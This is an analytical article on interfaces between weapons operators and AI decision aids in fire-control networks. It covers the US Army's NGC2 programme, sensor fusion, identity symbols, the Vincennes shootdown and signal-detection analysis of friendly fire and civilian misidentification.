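# Interfaces between weapons operators and AI decision aids: shared situation awareness and trust in fire-control networks

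## Operators, decision aids and the networks that connect them

A military decision aid is software that labels, ranks, predicts or recommends, and leaves the decision to a person. That person, the operator, sees the aid's output and uses, supervises or authorises a weapon. A fire-control network connects the two. It consists of linked sensors, command posts and weapons that pass information about possible targets and friendly forces.

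The operator uses all of this through an interface. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, written for the UN's disarmament research institute, Puscas (2022) uses the term for both hardware and software, from buttons and touchscreens to the dashboards on which a person monitors a system, changes its settings or overrides it. Puscas also distinguishes decision aids from autonomous weapons. Software that detects and classifies a target, then presents it to someone who can decide whether to engage, does not by itself make the weapon autonomous.

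Decision aids of this kind predate the current interest in AI. By the 1970s US air-defence commanders had a computer system, Missile Minder, that recommended which unit should engage which threat, and in the early 1980s the Patriot missile system built similar logic into the weapon itself, as Hawley, Mares and Giammanco recount in *The Human Side of Automation* (2005), a primer from the Army Research Laboratory. The network now extends to infantry leaders, who wear devices connected to it on their chests, and image-recognition software does some of the searching that soldiers used to do by eye.

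### From a sensor to a screen

In November 2025, officers of the US 4th Infantry Division described the path to reporters during Ivy Sting 2, an exercise at Fort Carson, Colorado. The transcript, the U.S. Army's *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025), lets readers follow one object, an old vehicle hulk on an artillery range.

1. A drone films the hulk. In the thin, windy air at Fort Carson each flight gave 30 to 40 minutes of useful time.
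2. Radio and satellite links carry the video to a transit point, and from there to cloud servers.
3. An aided target recognition model, software that searches images for objects it has learned to recognise, picks out the hulk and attaches a label: tank. The division had spent the previous week training the model to treat hulks as tanks.
4. The model's confidence affects what happens next. Some detections go to a person to sort out, while others arrive with a high-confidence label, which a person then looks at.
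5. The label can start a fire mission, a formal request for artillery, which travels to the guns through software named the Artillery Execution Suite.
6. The object appears as a symbol on the common operating picture, a shared map-like display of friendly, hostile, neutral and unknown objects.

The symbol represents a track, the system's running record of one object's position, movement and supposed identity. If a second drone or a forward observer reports the same hulk, the software has to combine the reports into one track, a process called fusion. The 25th Infantry Division tried a version of this path in Hawaii in February 2026. Forward observers used handheld devices to pull data from ground and air sensors, and the data went into a shared platform and the artillery software together. *Accelerating transformative technologies aids commanders' readiness across the Pacific* (Bailey, 2026)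 reports that algorithms then identified the type of data and published it to the artillery headquarters' common picture.

Besides labeling what appears in an image, a decision aid can rank video feeds or suggest targets. Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, who commanded the 4th Infantry Division, expected that as feeds multiplied, the software would also rank them so that tired people would know which to watch. In the Ivy Sting exercises, the models nominated targets, and the commander reviewed the information and decided whether to order a fire mission (Heininger, *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*, 2025). Labels are the easiest of these outputs to check, because a soldier can look at the picture. Checking a ranking would mean looking at everything the software placed lower, and checking a suggestion would mean redoing the reasoning behind it.

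The U.S. Army transcript is modest evidence of how well this works. Ellis had no figure for the time saved, and the model had dealt with a single target whose location the soldiers roughly knew. When a reporter asked whether humans always had eyes on the target before a decision to fire, Ellis agreed, adding that it was still early. Joseph Welch, the Army executive leading the effort, argued that even false detections do little harm, because soldiers reject them quickly and no longer have to search everywhere. That may be true for a hulk on a familiar range, but soldiers who stop searching everywhere will also stop finding targets the model missed. Welch also described soldiers' responses to recommendations as a form of training for the models. If so, a wrong label that a hurried soldier accepts could reinforce the models' error.

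### Who the operators are

The dismounted leader has the smallest screen of any operator. Nett Warrior, the Army's handheld system, began as a modified commercial smartphone worn in a chest mount and cabled to a radio. The Pentagon's test office (DOT&E) assessed it in 2014 with a cavalry troop in the Texas desert and a light infantry company in the Louisiana forest. DOT&E's *Nett Warrior Initial Operational Test and Evaluation Report* (2015) describes a map that shows the leader's own position, other leaders, friendly vehicles and enemy activity. Each device sends out its position every 30 seconds, or whenever the radio moves at least ten metres. When a leader files an observation report, an icon automatically appears on everyone else's map. The shared map worked within a platoon, but at company level only 44 percent of position messages got through, and the commander did not fully know where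 the company was.

Some squads also fly small drones, and their soldiers have had to watch the video themselves, for long periods and over large areas. The U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (2025) proposes using detection software to do part of this work.

A vehicle gunner looks through sights and cameras. Gunners used to learn to recognise enemy vehicles from flash cards, a retired general recalls in The National Interest's *Will AI Targeting Make Tank Gunners Obsolete?*. In the same article, General Dynamics Land Systems describes an aid for its Abrams and Stryker vehicles that alerts the crew to something out of place in the terrain and attaches a confidence figure, such as 80 percent for a Russian T-72 tank. In the company's harder example, the aid should distinguish a civilian in a forest with logs on one shoulder from a soldier with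 an anti-tank missile. The company's account of its product includes no error rates. Breaking Defense reported that a similar BAE Systems aid for the Bradley fighting vehicle was about to enter Army exercises. Future crews may see such labels inside a helmet display. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Army to rely heavily on artificial intelligence (AI) in crew stations* describes plans for software that follows threats, including people, across several colour and thermal cameras.

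An air-defence crew usually has no direct view of the target. It watches tracks on a console, and against a ballistic missile it may have time for little else. Hawley and colleagues describe the crew's job as supervisory control, in which the computer runs the process from moment to moment while people set goals, monitor and intervene. In both Gulf wars, Patriot crews engaged missiles in a fully automatic mode that they monitored. They had successes against missiles, but there were also what Hawley and colleagues judge to be an unacceptable number of friendly-fire engagements, especially in 2003. Their primer uses the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-step scale of automation, which runs from a computer that offers no help to one that acts alone and ignores the operator. A decision aid belongs on the lower steps, where the computer offers a set of actions, narrows it or suggests one. Patriot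 in automatic mode was well above those steps, so its history matters to anyone building an aid that might later be given more autonomy.

### Next Generation Command and Control

The US Army is trying to put such operators on one network through Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed NGC2 in *Army Modernization*, published on 20 August 2026. The review divides the system into four layers, each with its own programme manager.

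| Layer | Purpose | Funding requested for fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The tools and common operating picture that soldiers use | $215 million |
| Data | A common source of information for the applications, with AI services to analyse and share it | $140 million |
| Infrastructure | Storage and computing, with or without a cloud connection | $1,211 million |
| Transport | Radios and satellite links that move the information | $1,742 million |

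An operator sees only the application layer, but a fault in any other layer can change what appears on the screen. A lost radio link can leave an old position on the map, and a poor model in the data layer can add a wrong label. Nett Warrior devices remain part of the design and now have access to Wi-Fi, 5G and radios that form their own local network. The common operating picture was still in development when GAO reported.

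The 4th Infantry Division has tested all four layers of NGC2, while the 25th has tested NGC2 software on equipment from an earlier stopgap programme. The Army's tentative goal is to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032. GAO found that the Army had neither a schedule showing which units would get the system in which year nor an estimate of its lifetime cost. GAO examined user feedback, schedule and cost, but not whether soldiers judge better with the new screens.

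The Army had tested NGC2 in the Mojave Desert in July. Leaders declared the test a success, although soldiers had to cool overheating equipment with T-shirts soaked in ice water. Lawrence (2026), in *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*, adds that soldiers there were also handling new drones that were not connected to NGC2 at the time. A drone outside the network adds nothing to the shared picture, and an empty area on the map can mean either that nobody is there or that nobody has reported. The contract, awarded since the audit, pays the defence company Anduril to extend the common data layer, first to I Corps, which is responsible for the Pacific.

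III Armored Corps in Texas is receiving only the transport and infrastructure layers of NGC2 for now (Lawrence, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*, 2026). In mid-October the Army gave nine companies $93.6 million to build applications (Ceder, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*, 2026). The commander of I Corps said that equipping his corps by the end of fiscal 2027 would depend on resources outside his control (Ceder, *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*, 2026). For some years, soldiers in neighbouring units may therefore see pictures produced by different generations of equipment.

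### Situation awareness

These screens should improve situation awareness, a term that armies use loosely. Hawley and colleagues adopt the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley's definition, which has three levels: perceiving the elements in the environment, comprehending their meaning, and projecting their status into the near future. A leader who sees a vehicle symbol by a bridge has reached the first level. Understanding that it is an enemy vehicle covering the crossing is the second, and anticipating that it will still be there when the platoon arrives is the third.

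A map display helps most with perception. The leader may read every symbol correctly and still misunderstand what they mean together, and a wrong label at the start carries errors into every judgment based on it. Automation can also erode the awareness it should support. Hawley and colleagues cite research from the early 1980s showing that even highly motivated people struggle to watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. A supervisor whose system nearly always works has to watch this kind of display.

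Shared situation awareness means that team members agree on the facts each of them needs for their own task. A gunner and a medic can have different screens, for example, but they need to agree on where their own people are.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude towards the aid, and reliance is acting on its output. Operators often rely on an aid they trust, but not always. A gunner who doubts the aid may follow it because there is no time to look again, and one who trusts it may ignore it because the target is in plain view. The results of a trust questionnaire are therefore not enough to predict what an operator will do.

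An operator can err by following an aid that is wrong or by ignoring one that is right. Automation bias is a form of the first error, in which the operator follows the aid, or fails to look further, when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. Hawley and colleagues describe the mechanism as a loss of attention to contradictory sources, which suggests that putting the contradictory evidence on the screen may not be enough. The second error gets less notice but can be just as lethal, because an operator who has seen too many false alarms may dismiss a correct warning that the figures ahead are friendly.

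Puscas treats both over-trust and under-trust as inherent risks of working with autonomous systems and expects machine learning to make them worse. The usual proposed remedy is calibrated trust, which matches the aid's reliability in each case rather than its average reliability. Suppose an aid labels vehicles correctly nine times in ten, and all its errors involve one type of friendly vehicle seen from behind. An operator who assumes 90 percent reliability in every case is right about the average but will trust the aid too much whenever that vehicle appears from behind.

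### Sensitivity and response bias

Combat identification means deciding whether a detected person or object is friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. Experiments often reduce it to a choice between engaging and holding fire, and measure two rates. H is the share of enemies that the operator engages, and F is the share of friends or other non-enemies that the operator engages by mistake. Neither rate is very informative alone, since an operator who fires at everything has a perfect H.

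Signal detection theory, a statistical method common in psychology, turns the pair into two more informative numbers:

- Sensitivity: d' = z(H) - z(F)
- Response bias: c = -0.5[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is about 0.84 and z(0.20) is about -0.84. Sensitivity measures how well the operator tells friend from enemy, and is 0 when the operator is guessing. Response bias, c, measures how inclined the operator is to engage at all, and is negative when the operator is inclined to fire and positive when the operator is reluctant.

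Without an aid, a hypothetical crew engages 80 percent of enemies (H = 0.80) and 20 percent of friends (F = 0.20), which gives a d' of about 1.68 and a c of 0. With an aid, H rises to 0.95 while F stays at 0.20. The crew now tells friend from enemy better, with a d' of about 2.49, but it is also readier to engage, with a c of about -0.40.

The crew still fires on one in five friendly soldiers, so the aid has not made them any safer. The crew has in effect used the whole benefit of the aid to hit more enemies. With the same new sensitivity and no bias toward firing or holding fire, it would have engaged about 89 percent of enemies and 11 percent of friends. If it had reached an H of 0.95 only by becoming more willing to fire, with d' still at 1.68, F would have risen to about 0.48.

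The two numbers have limits. The formulas assume that evidence about friends and evidence about enemies vary by the same amount, and z has no finite value at a rate of 0 or 1, so researchers must adjust the rates of a participant who never fires on a friend. The formulas also don't account for how many friends and civilians are present. If an operator meets fifty civilians for every enemy, an F of 0.20 means ten mistaken engagements for each enemy met. A single d' for a whole experiment can also hide automation bias, which researchers can detect only by scoring trials where the aid was wrong separately from trials where it was right.

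### The design problem

According to Heininger, the Army's stated goal is for humans to make decisions at machine speed. Its officials also promise that commanders will keep the final judgement. The Army can do both only if a person can do something useful in the time the machine leaves, which may be a few seconds.

In those seconds the operator may have time to look at the image behind one label. The operator cannot check the feeds that the software ranked lower, the position reports that never arrived or the images used to train the model to recognize a tank. Storage and computing power also tend to be more limited near the front. Col. Chris Anderson, who manages the Army's data and AI work, told Heininger that strategic-level AI has almost unlimited storage and computing, whereas "down at the foxhole, it's an entirely different story." Operators with the least time to question an aid's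 output may therefore be relying on the aids with the fewest resources.

Many designs rely on the operator to catch the aid's mistakes. Hawley and colleagues warned in 2005 that people left with only the tasks a machine does not do are unlikely to take over well when it fails. Those operators are still accountable for the result. An interface therefore has to show the operator, within seconds, the few facts that should change the decision, and make clear when a label is uncertain.

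## How many reports become one symbol on the screen

A symbol on a common operating picture may come from one drone image or from a dozen reports from radars, radios and soldiers, and it usually looks the same either way. Fusion software decides which reports concern the same object, combines them, assigns an identity and draws the symbol. Each of these four steps discards information that an operator might need when deciding whether to believe the symbol.

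### What each step discards

Software matches reports to objects mostly by position, speed and time, a step engineers call association. If a drone films a truck at a crossroads and a radar detects a moving vehicle 100 metres away a minute later, the software has to decide whether they saw one vehicle or two. The operator then cannot tell how close the decision was. If the software merges two real vehicles, the symbol for an armoured car can hide an ambulance. Tracks also break when an object passes under trees or leaves a sensor's view. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (Farrell, 2022) describes how software can join a new track to one it lost earlier. The new track then inherits the old one's history, including its point of origin and supposed intent. A mistaken join could give a farmer's truck the record of an enemy vehicle.

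Combining the reports hides how far they disagreed. A fused position halfway between two sightings may be a place where neither sensor detected anything. Combining evidence about identity raises a similar problem. *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration* (Ralston, 1999) analyses a hypothetical air-defence system with four sources: an IFF query, a sensor that recognises aircraft without their cooperation, a human observer and a network that shares tracks. Each source has two or three possible outputs, which makes 54 combinations. For each combination, Ralston calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a hostile aircraft is to produce it than a friendly one. In the paper's invented figures, 90 percent of hostile aircraft and 40 percent of friendly ones fail to answer the IFF query, so a hostile aircraft is only 2.25 times as likely to be silent. If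 one aircraft in ten is hostile, a silent one still has an 80 percent chance of being friendly.

The software then turns the combined evidence into a label. Ralston uses five: friend, unknown-assume friend, unknown evaluated, unknown-assume enemy and hostile. The boundaries between them depend on how common enemies are and on commanders' subjective judgement of how serious each kind of mistake is. A policy change can therefore turn "unknown" into "assume enemy" for the same sensor readings. An operator who does not know this may count the same danger twice, by adding a personal sense that the area is dangerous to a label that already assumes many enemies nearby. Labels can also have local meanings, like the "tank" label for hulks at Fort Carson.

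Drawing the symbol removes most of the information that remains after the reports are combined. The symbol sits at an exact point even if the object could be anywhere within several hundred metres, and it may mark where the object was some minutes ago.

### Four difficulties in identifying an object

Farrell, writing for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, says fusion software has to handle uncertain evidence, ambiguous association, conflicting sources and an incomplete list of possible identities. A single label can hide all four problems. A display should distinguish them because they require different responses from the operator.

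Evidence is uncertain when it narrows the possibilities without settling them, as when a sensor establishes that an aircraft is a fighter but not which type. Farrell arranges identities in a tree, from broad categories such as "air" down to particular models. The software starts with the most specific labels and moves up the tree as long as the loss of detail stays within a set limit. The operator then sees "fighter" instead of a list of three models with a number beside each, which Farrell considers too much for a busy person to evaluate quickly.

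Ambiguous association is more dangerous, because the evidence can be sound and still belong to the wrong object. In an example adapted from Farrell, one track has 90 percent of its weight on "adversary" and 10 percent on "civilian", and a second track has the reverse. After the tracks cross, the sensors cannot establish which object is which. Older systems either relabelled both as unknown, which discarded useful knowledge, or left both labels alone, which gave each a 50 percent chance of being wrong. Farrell's method gives both tracks the same combined record. Multiplying the two earlier weights for each identity gives 9 percent for "adversary" (0.9 × 0.1) and 9 percent for "civilian". The remaining 82 percent goes to "one or the other".

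Suppose a new image then gives 90 percent weight to "civilian" for one of the tracks. That track's weight on "civilian" rises to about 82 percent, with 9 percent on "adversary" and 9 percent recorded as conflict. Farrell adds that software could now deduce that the other object is the adversary, which would save time. The deduction is risky because it would put a hostile label on an object that no sensor had identified since the crossing. It holds only if exactly two objects entered the crossing and both original identifications were right. A display could link the two symbols with a line from the moment they cross, and mark the second label as inferred until a sensor confirms it.

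A vehicle can be labeled "unknown" because sources conflict or because there is no evidence about it. The operator needs someone to look at the vehicle if nobody has, but needs to find out which source is wrong if, for example, an image-recognition model labels the vehicle hostile while its own radio reports it as friendly. The display could name the sources that disagree and show what each reported.

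An incomplete list of identities can mislead even when every source works properly. Farrell illustrates this with a well-known puzzle about two doctors. One thinks a patient's headaches are 99 percent likely to come from migraine and 1 percent from a stroke, while the other gives allergies 99 percent and a stroke 1 percent. Standard ways of combining the two opinions eliminate migraine and allergies, because one doctor or the other gave each no chance, and leave a stroke as a certainty. Under the transferable belief model, which Farrell favours, a stroke gets only 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 percent. The other 99.99 percent counts as evidence that the answer is not on the list.

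That is more sensible, although the same result would appear if one doctor were mistaken. On a battlefield, a model trained only on tanks, trucks and artillery might encounter a combine harvester. The display should then be able to show that no listed identity fits well, instead of showing the least bad one.

### Counting one sighting twice

Agreement between sources should raise an operator's confidence only to the extent that those sources observed the object independently. Ralston warns that data on a track network may reflect earlier visual sightings or electronic identifications, but assumes for simplicity that the sources are independent. A small example shows how much that assumption can matter.

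Suppose the odds that an object is hostile are 1 to 1 before any report arrives. Two reports then arrive, each favouring "hostile" by 4 to 1.

- If the reports are independent, the odds are 1 × 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, and the probability of "hostile" is 16/17, or 94 percent.
- If both repeat one original sighting, the odds are 1 × 4 = 4 to 1, and the probability is 4/5, or 80 percent.

Counting the same sighting twice cuts the apparent chance of a mistake from one in five to one in seventeen. The effect can be worse where enemies are rare, because it can make an unlikely threat look probable. If nine in ten objects are harmless, one such sighting raises the probability of "hostile" to 31 percent, and counting it twice gives 64 percent.

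This error is easy to make on a network. A drone operator reports a man carrying a tube, a platoon leader passes the report on, and a neighbouring company enters it again with slightly different coordinates. Other reports are partly independent. A leader who has seen a colleague's report on Nett Warrior may expect an enemy before looking at the vehicle. Two recognition models that process the same video can misread the same shadow in the same way. In these cases the correct figure is somewhere between 80 and 94 percent, and it may be that nobody knows where.

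When four reports come from one sighting, a display that shows "4 reports" encourages operators to double count. Showing "1 sighting, 3 relays" would discourage this. To do so, the software has to keep each report's provenance, a record of who or what made the original observation and how it reached the screen. If a report arrives without provenance, the cautious choice is to treat it as a possible repeat.

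### Symbols between friend and hostile

Map symbols compress identity into a colour and an outline. MIL-STD-2525D, a US military standard for these symbols, has seven main identities.

| Identity | Meaning | Usual outline for a land unit |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | Nobody has yet tried to identify the track | Yellow, four-lobed, dashed |
| Unknown | An evaluation did not identify the track | Yellow, four-lobed, solid |
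| Assumed friend | Probably friendly, judging by its behaviour, characteristics or origin | Blue rectangle, dashed |
| Friend | Friendly | Blue rectangle, solid |
| Neutral | Neither supports nor opposes friendly forces | Green square, solid |
| Suspect | Possibly hostile, judging by its behaviour, characteristics or origin | Red diamond, dashed |
| Hostile | Enemy | Red diamond, solid |

It is useful to distinguish "pending", which means that nobody has tried to identify an object, from "unknown", which means that someone tried and failed. On a small screen, however, the only visible difference is a broken line. The same dashes can also mark a planned or expected position, so an operator may not know whether the object's identity or its presence is in doubt. A dashed red diamond also does not show whether it came from one weak sighting or from a conflict between two strong ones.

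Designers have also tried to show doubt by degrading the symbol itself, for example by blurring it or blending a friendly icon with a hostile one. In *Utilizing Graphical Formats to Convey Uncertainty in a Decision-Making Task* (2002), Finger and Bisantz found that participants could put sets of degraded icons in order of certainty. In a simulated radar task, people who saw only degraded icons did as well as people who had numerical probabilities, and better on some measures. The result is encouraging, but a laboratory screen is easier to read than a handheld in sunlight, where a blurred icon may look like a dirty display. Blur also shows the amount of doubt but not its cause.

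### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airport. About seven minutes later two of the cruiser's missiles hit the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that the airliner had climbed steadily within its assigned airway and had sent a civilian IFF code throughout. Aegis, the ship's combat system, recorded all of this correctly. But the crew told the commanding officer, Captain Will Rogers, that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship and gaining speed.

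The F-14 label began with a military code matched to the wrong aircraft. According to the US Department of Defense, the sailor responsible for identifying aircraft selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The IFF query covered a fixed area, which the sailor had to move by hand to follow the aircraft. That area was still near the airport when a code linked with Iranian F-14s appeared on the sailor's indicator. Investigators thought the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far. The main Aegis computers never attached the code to the airliner. A crew member still tagged the track "F-14" on the ship's large displays, and the tag did not show that it was based on one brief reply on a separate instrument. When an officer called out that the aircraft might be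 commercial, Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement, but the crew kept treating it as a fighter.

An operator had labelled the track "unknown-assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued in his endorsement of the inquiry that the captain would have had to treat such a track as he would an F-14. In Ralston's scheme, crews generally engage only tracks labelled "hostile", but if Crowe was right, that distinction did little to protect the airliner.

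The large displays showed where each track was and how fast it was moving, but not its altitude in real time. Altitude appeared as a number on a small text readout at each console. To learn whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to read the number, remember it and read it again. The US Department of Defense recorded the airliner at about 11,000 feet when it was 15 nautical miles away and at almost 13,000 feet when the first missile left the ship. During that interval a petty officer repeatedly reported a descent over the internal voice circuit. The officer advising Rogers on air threats did not check the readout directly in front of him, which would have shown the climb. Rogers kept his own display on the gunboats. Only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire.

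Crowe recommended studying a simple "ascending" or "descending" indication for the large displays. He doubted that the false report of a descent had been decisive, but General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought it may have been pivotal.

Accounts still differ on why the crew reported a descent, but one explanation is that the airliner's track number changed. Vincennes first numbered it 4474. The frigate USS Sides was also tracking it, and when Aegis matched the two tracks, it adopted the number from Sides, 4131. Dotterway's master's thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (1992), which draws on interviews with Rogers, reports that no alert drew operators' attention to the change. Another ship then happened to give 4474 to a US Navy A-6 attack jet over the Gulf of Oman. In this account, Rogers asked what 4474 was doing, an operator typed in the number instead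 of selecting the symbol, and the console returned data for the jet, which was descending.

The ship's tapes partly support this. They show a console operator selecting track number 4474 for five seconds, when it belonged to an aircraft 110 nautical miles away at 11,900 feet. Cox (2018), the director of the US Navy's history office, accepts in *The Fog of War* that the renumbering caused the false report. The US Department of Defense had ruled out a track crossover, but its finding concerned two aircraft sharing the number 4131, which is not what Dotterway describes.

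The timing is a bigger problem for the theory. On the inquiry's timeline, the jet's track disappeared from the system forty seconds after that brief look, before the petty officer first reported a descent. A five-second look also cannot easily explain reports that continued until the missile launch. One operator did recall an earlier descent, when the airliner was between 25 and 20 miles away, which fits the theory better.

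The inquiry preferred a psychological explanation, "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new information to fit an expected story. But the Navy's medical team thought it highly implausible that five or more people would share one misperception, according to a passage in Rogers's memoir that Roberts (1992) cites in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*. The crew's memories may, however, have converged afterwards. Several crew members recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, and the inquiry traced one such memory to the height of the falling airliner 33 seconds after the missile hit.

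Roberts, who supervised Dotterway's thesis, suspects that nobody will ever settle the question. The ship did not record its internal voice circuits, and investigators could not recover what Rogers and his senior advisers had selected on their consoles. The case for the track number also involves double counting, since Dotterway relied partly on Rogers, who had his own decision to defend.

Both explanations support similar changes to the interface. When a track's number changes, the display should temporarily show the old number beside the new one, and the network should not assign the old number to another track nearby. Operators should be able to point at an object when asking about it. An arrow beside the altitude showing climb or descent would have exposed a false report of descent, whether the error came from stress or from another aircraft's data. An operator who types a track number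 into a present-day AI aid could still get a correct answer about the wrong object.

### Showing sources at once or on request

Putting every source beside every symbol would cover the map, especially on a handheld. The display could instead show sources only when the operator taps a symbol, but people tend to ask for more information when something already seems wrong, so they may never check a symbol that looks certain but is wrong. On Vincennes, the officer advising Rogers could have seen the correct altitude by glancing at his console, but he trusted his colleagues and, as he told the US Department of Defense, "had no reason to doubt them".

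The same case is an argument against showing everything. After visiting a mock-up of the Aegis displays, Crowe thought a captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest. He wanted the vital items on the large display so that officers would not have to look back and forth. The crew already had more data than they could use, and the voice circuit was so busy that they struggled to pass information over it.

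A reasonable compromise is to always show the few facts that could reverse a decision. These include the number of separate original sightings, any disagreement between sources, any identity that the software inferred without a new observation and, for aircraft, whether they are climbing or descending. Images, times and relays can appear only when the operator taps the symbol. A symbol based on two independent sensors that agree then stays plain, while a doubtful one draws the operator's attention without a tap.

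If this arrangement puts a warning on most symbols in a crowded area, operators may learn to ignore the warnings. One accident is also too little evidence to establish how often a conflict marker would prevent a wrong decision or delay a right one. And software cannot flag a disagreement that no one has reported. The captain of Sides had judged the aircraft to be an airliner but, as Cox recounts, did not transmit his assessment, because he assumed that Vincennes had the better picture.

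## Showing how sure the system is

An operator who knows where a label came from still has to judge how likely it is to be right. Rifle-mounted identification aids give very little help with this. A unit on the rifle sends a coded laser query, and a device on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. The shooter then gets one of two results, "friend" or "unknown". The US Army worked on such aids for vehicles and individual soldiers after the 1991 Gulf War, in which friendly fire killed 35 Americans and wounded 72, according to the Army Research Laboratory study *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (Kogler, 2003).

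A "friend" result is strong evidence, but "unknown" means only that no valid reply came back. The person may be an enemy, a civilian, an ally whose army never issued the device, or a friendly soldier with a flat battery. An earlier estimate put the hardware's reliability at nearly 99 percent, but that figure does not cover friends who have no device. "No reply" would be a more accurate label than "unknown", which on military maps means that someone evaluated a track and failed to identify it.

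### What no reply means

Suppose a soldier meets 100 people in each of two places, and 95 percent of friends' devices reply.

| | Village | Front line |
|---|---|---|
| Friends | 60 | 50 |
| Civilians | 30 | 10 |
| Enemies | 10 | 40 |
| Friends who do not reply (average) | 3 | 2.5 |
| Everyone who does not reply | 43 | 52.5 |
| Enemies among those who do not reply | 23% | 76% |

In the village, 30 of the 43 people who do not reply are civilians and three are friends, so a soldier who treated a missing reply as a sign of an enemy would be wrong more than three times in four. On the front line, the same soldier with the same device would be right about three times in four.

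Better hardware would hardly change this. If every friend's device replied, the three friends in the village would be safer, but the share of enemies among the people who did not reply would rise only from 23 to 25 percent. That share depends mostly on how many civilians and enemies are nearby, which the aid cannot measure, so someone has to estimate it. At the front line, a screen that showed "76% hostile" would make the planners' estimate look like a measurement, even though it could be badly wrong. If the front line really held 30 civilians and 20 enemies, only 38 percent of the people who did not reply would be enemies.

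Soldiers respond to expectations about who is around, though not always usefully. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), the closing report of a Canadian defence research project, describes an experiment in which 28 reservists patrolled a simulated village. Before some blocks of trials, they read a warning of a general threat. After the warning they reported more hostile contacts, but they were not significantly better at finding the real ones, and they mistook friends and neutral people for enemies slightly more often.

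### A live-fire test

In the autumn of 2002, Kogler tested a simulated rifle-mounted aid with twelve military police soldiers and live ammunition. Each run had ten enemy and five friendly silhouettes, which differed only in camouflage and stayed up for three or four seconds. The soldiers wore goggles that let through 75, 10 or 2 percent of the light, with the darkest close to dusk. They shot without an aid, with an aid that identified all five friends, and with an aid that identified three and labeled the other two "unknown". They knew in advance which version they had.

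With the perfect aid, nobody shot any of the 180 friendly targets. The results for the weaker aid are less simple.

| Light through goggles | Friends shot, no aid | Friends shot, weaker aid | Share shot of friends the aid did not name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20 of 60 | 9 of 60 | 9 of 24 (38%) |
| 10% | 22 of 60 | 12 of 60 | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| 2% | 41 of 60 | 17 of 60 | 17 of 24 (71%) |

The last column assumes that no soldier shot a target the aid had identified as a friend. This is fairly safe, since no soldier did so with the perfect aid, and none shot more than two friends in any run with the weaker one.

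The weaker aid cut the number of friendly targets shot from 83 to 38, but only friends whose devices replied benefited. Soldiers using it shot 53 percent of the friends whose devices did not reply, compared with 46 percent of all friends when there was no aid. Twelve soldiers are too few to establish that difference, although some individual results point the same way. One soldier in the darkest goggles shot both friends that the weaker aid did not identify, but shot none of the five friends in the run without an aid.

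The soldiers' behaviour was not unreasonable on that range, because there were no civilians and two-thirds of the targets were enemies. Even with the weaker aid, ten of the twelve targets that came back "unknown" were enemies. The same behaviour in the village above would mostly kill civilians, and the experiment cannot show whether soldiers would act differently there.

Kogler also asked the soldiers how much they had relied on their eyes and how much on the aid. They gave their own vision about 40 percent of the weight with the weaker aid and about 30 percent with the perfect one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The level of light mattered much more, and in the darkest goggles they relied heavily on either version of the aid. Using the aid did not make them slower. A query took 1.9 seconds on average, but they first shot at an enemy after 3.3 seconds with the aid and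 3.4 without.

### Whether people adjust to an aid's reliability

Outside an experiment, operators often have to work out an aid's reliability for themselves. Dzindolet and colleagues (2001), in *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, showed 91 college students 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, and asked whether a camouflaged soldier was present. Some students had an aid that was correct about 90, 75 or 60 percent of the time. The rate of misuse (relying on the aid when it was wrong) was 0.27, and the rate of disuse (rejecting it when it was right) was 0.13. Misuse was more common at all three levels of reliability.

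Whether over-reliance is the bigger problem depends on how often the aid is wrong. If each rate is a share of the slides on which that mistake was possible, an aid that is right 90 percent of the time would lead to about 6 errors of misuse and about 26 of disuse over 226 slides, because it would be wrong on only 23 of them. The students would also have made some of the "misuse" errors without any aid.

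An aid's reliability also affects how readily experts report a target. Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2007), in *The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System*, studied 12 expert analysts of radar images. When the aid was more reliable, the analysts were readier to report a target, so they found more of the real targets but also reported more false ones.

How far should an operator's readiness shift? Signal detection theory gives an answer. Among people who do not reply, let E be the number of enemies and N the number of everyone else. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best response bias is

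c = ln(N/E) / d'

For an operator whose unaided eyesight gives a d' of 1.68, the best c is about 0.71 in the village (N = 33, E = 10) and about -0.69 on the front line (N = 12.5, E = 40). A positive c means reluctance to engage. But the mistakes are not equally bad. If killing a friend or civilian counts as ten times worse than missing an enemy, the formula adds ln(10)/d', or about 1.37, to both values of c, and the operator should be reluctant to engage even on the front line. The factor of ten is only an illustration, but it shows that deciding whether to engage requires a judgement of how bad each mistake would be, as well as a percentage on a screen.

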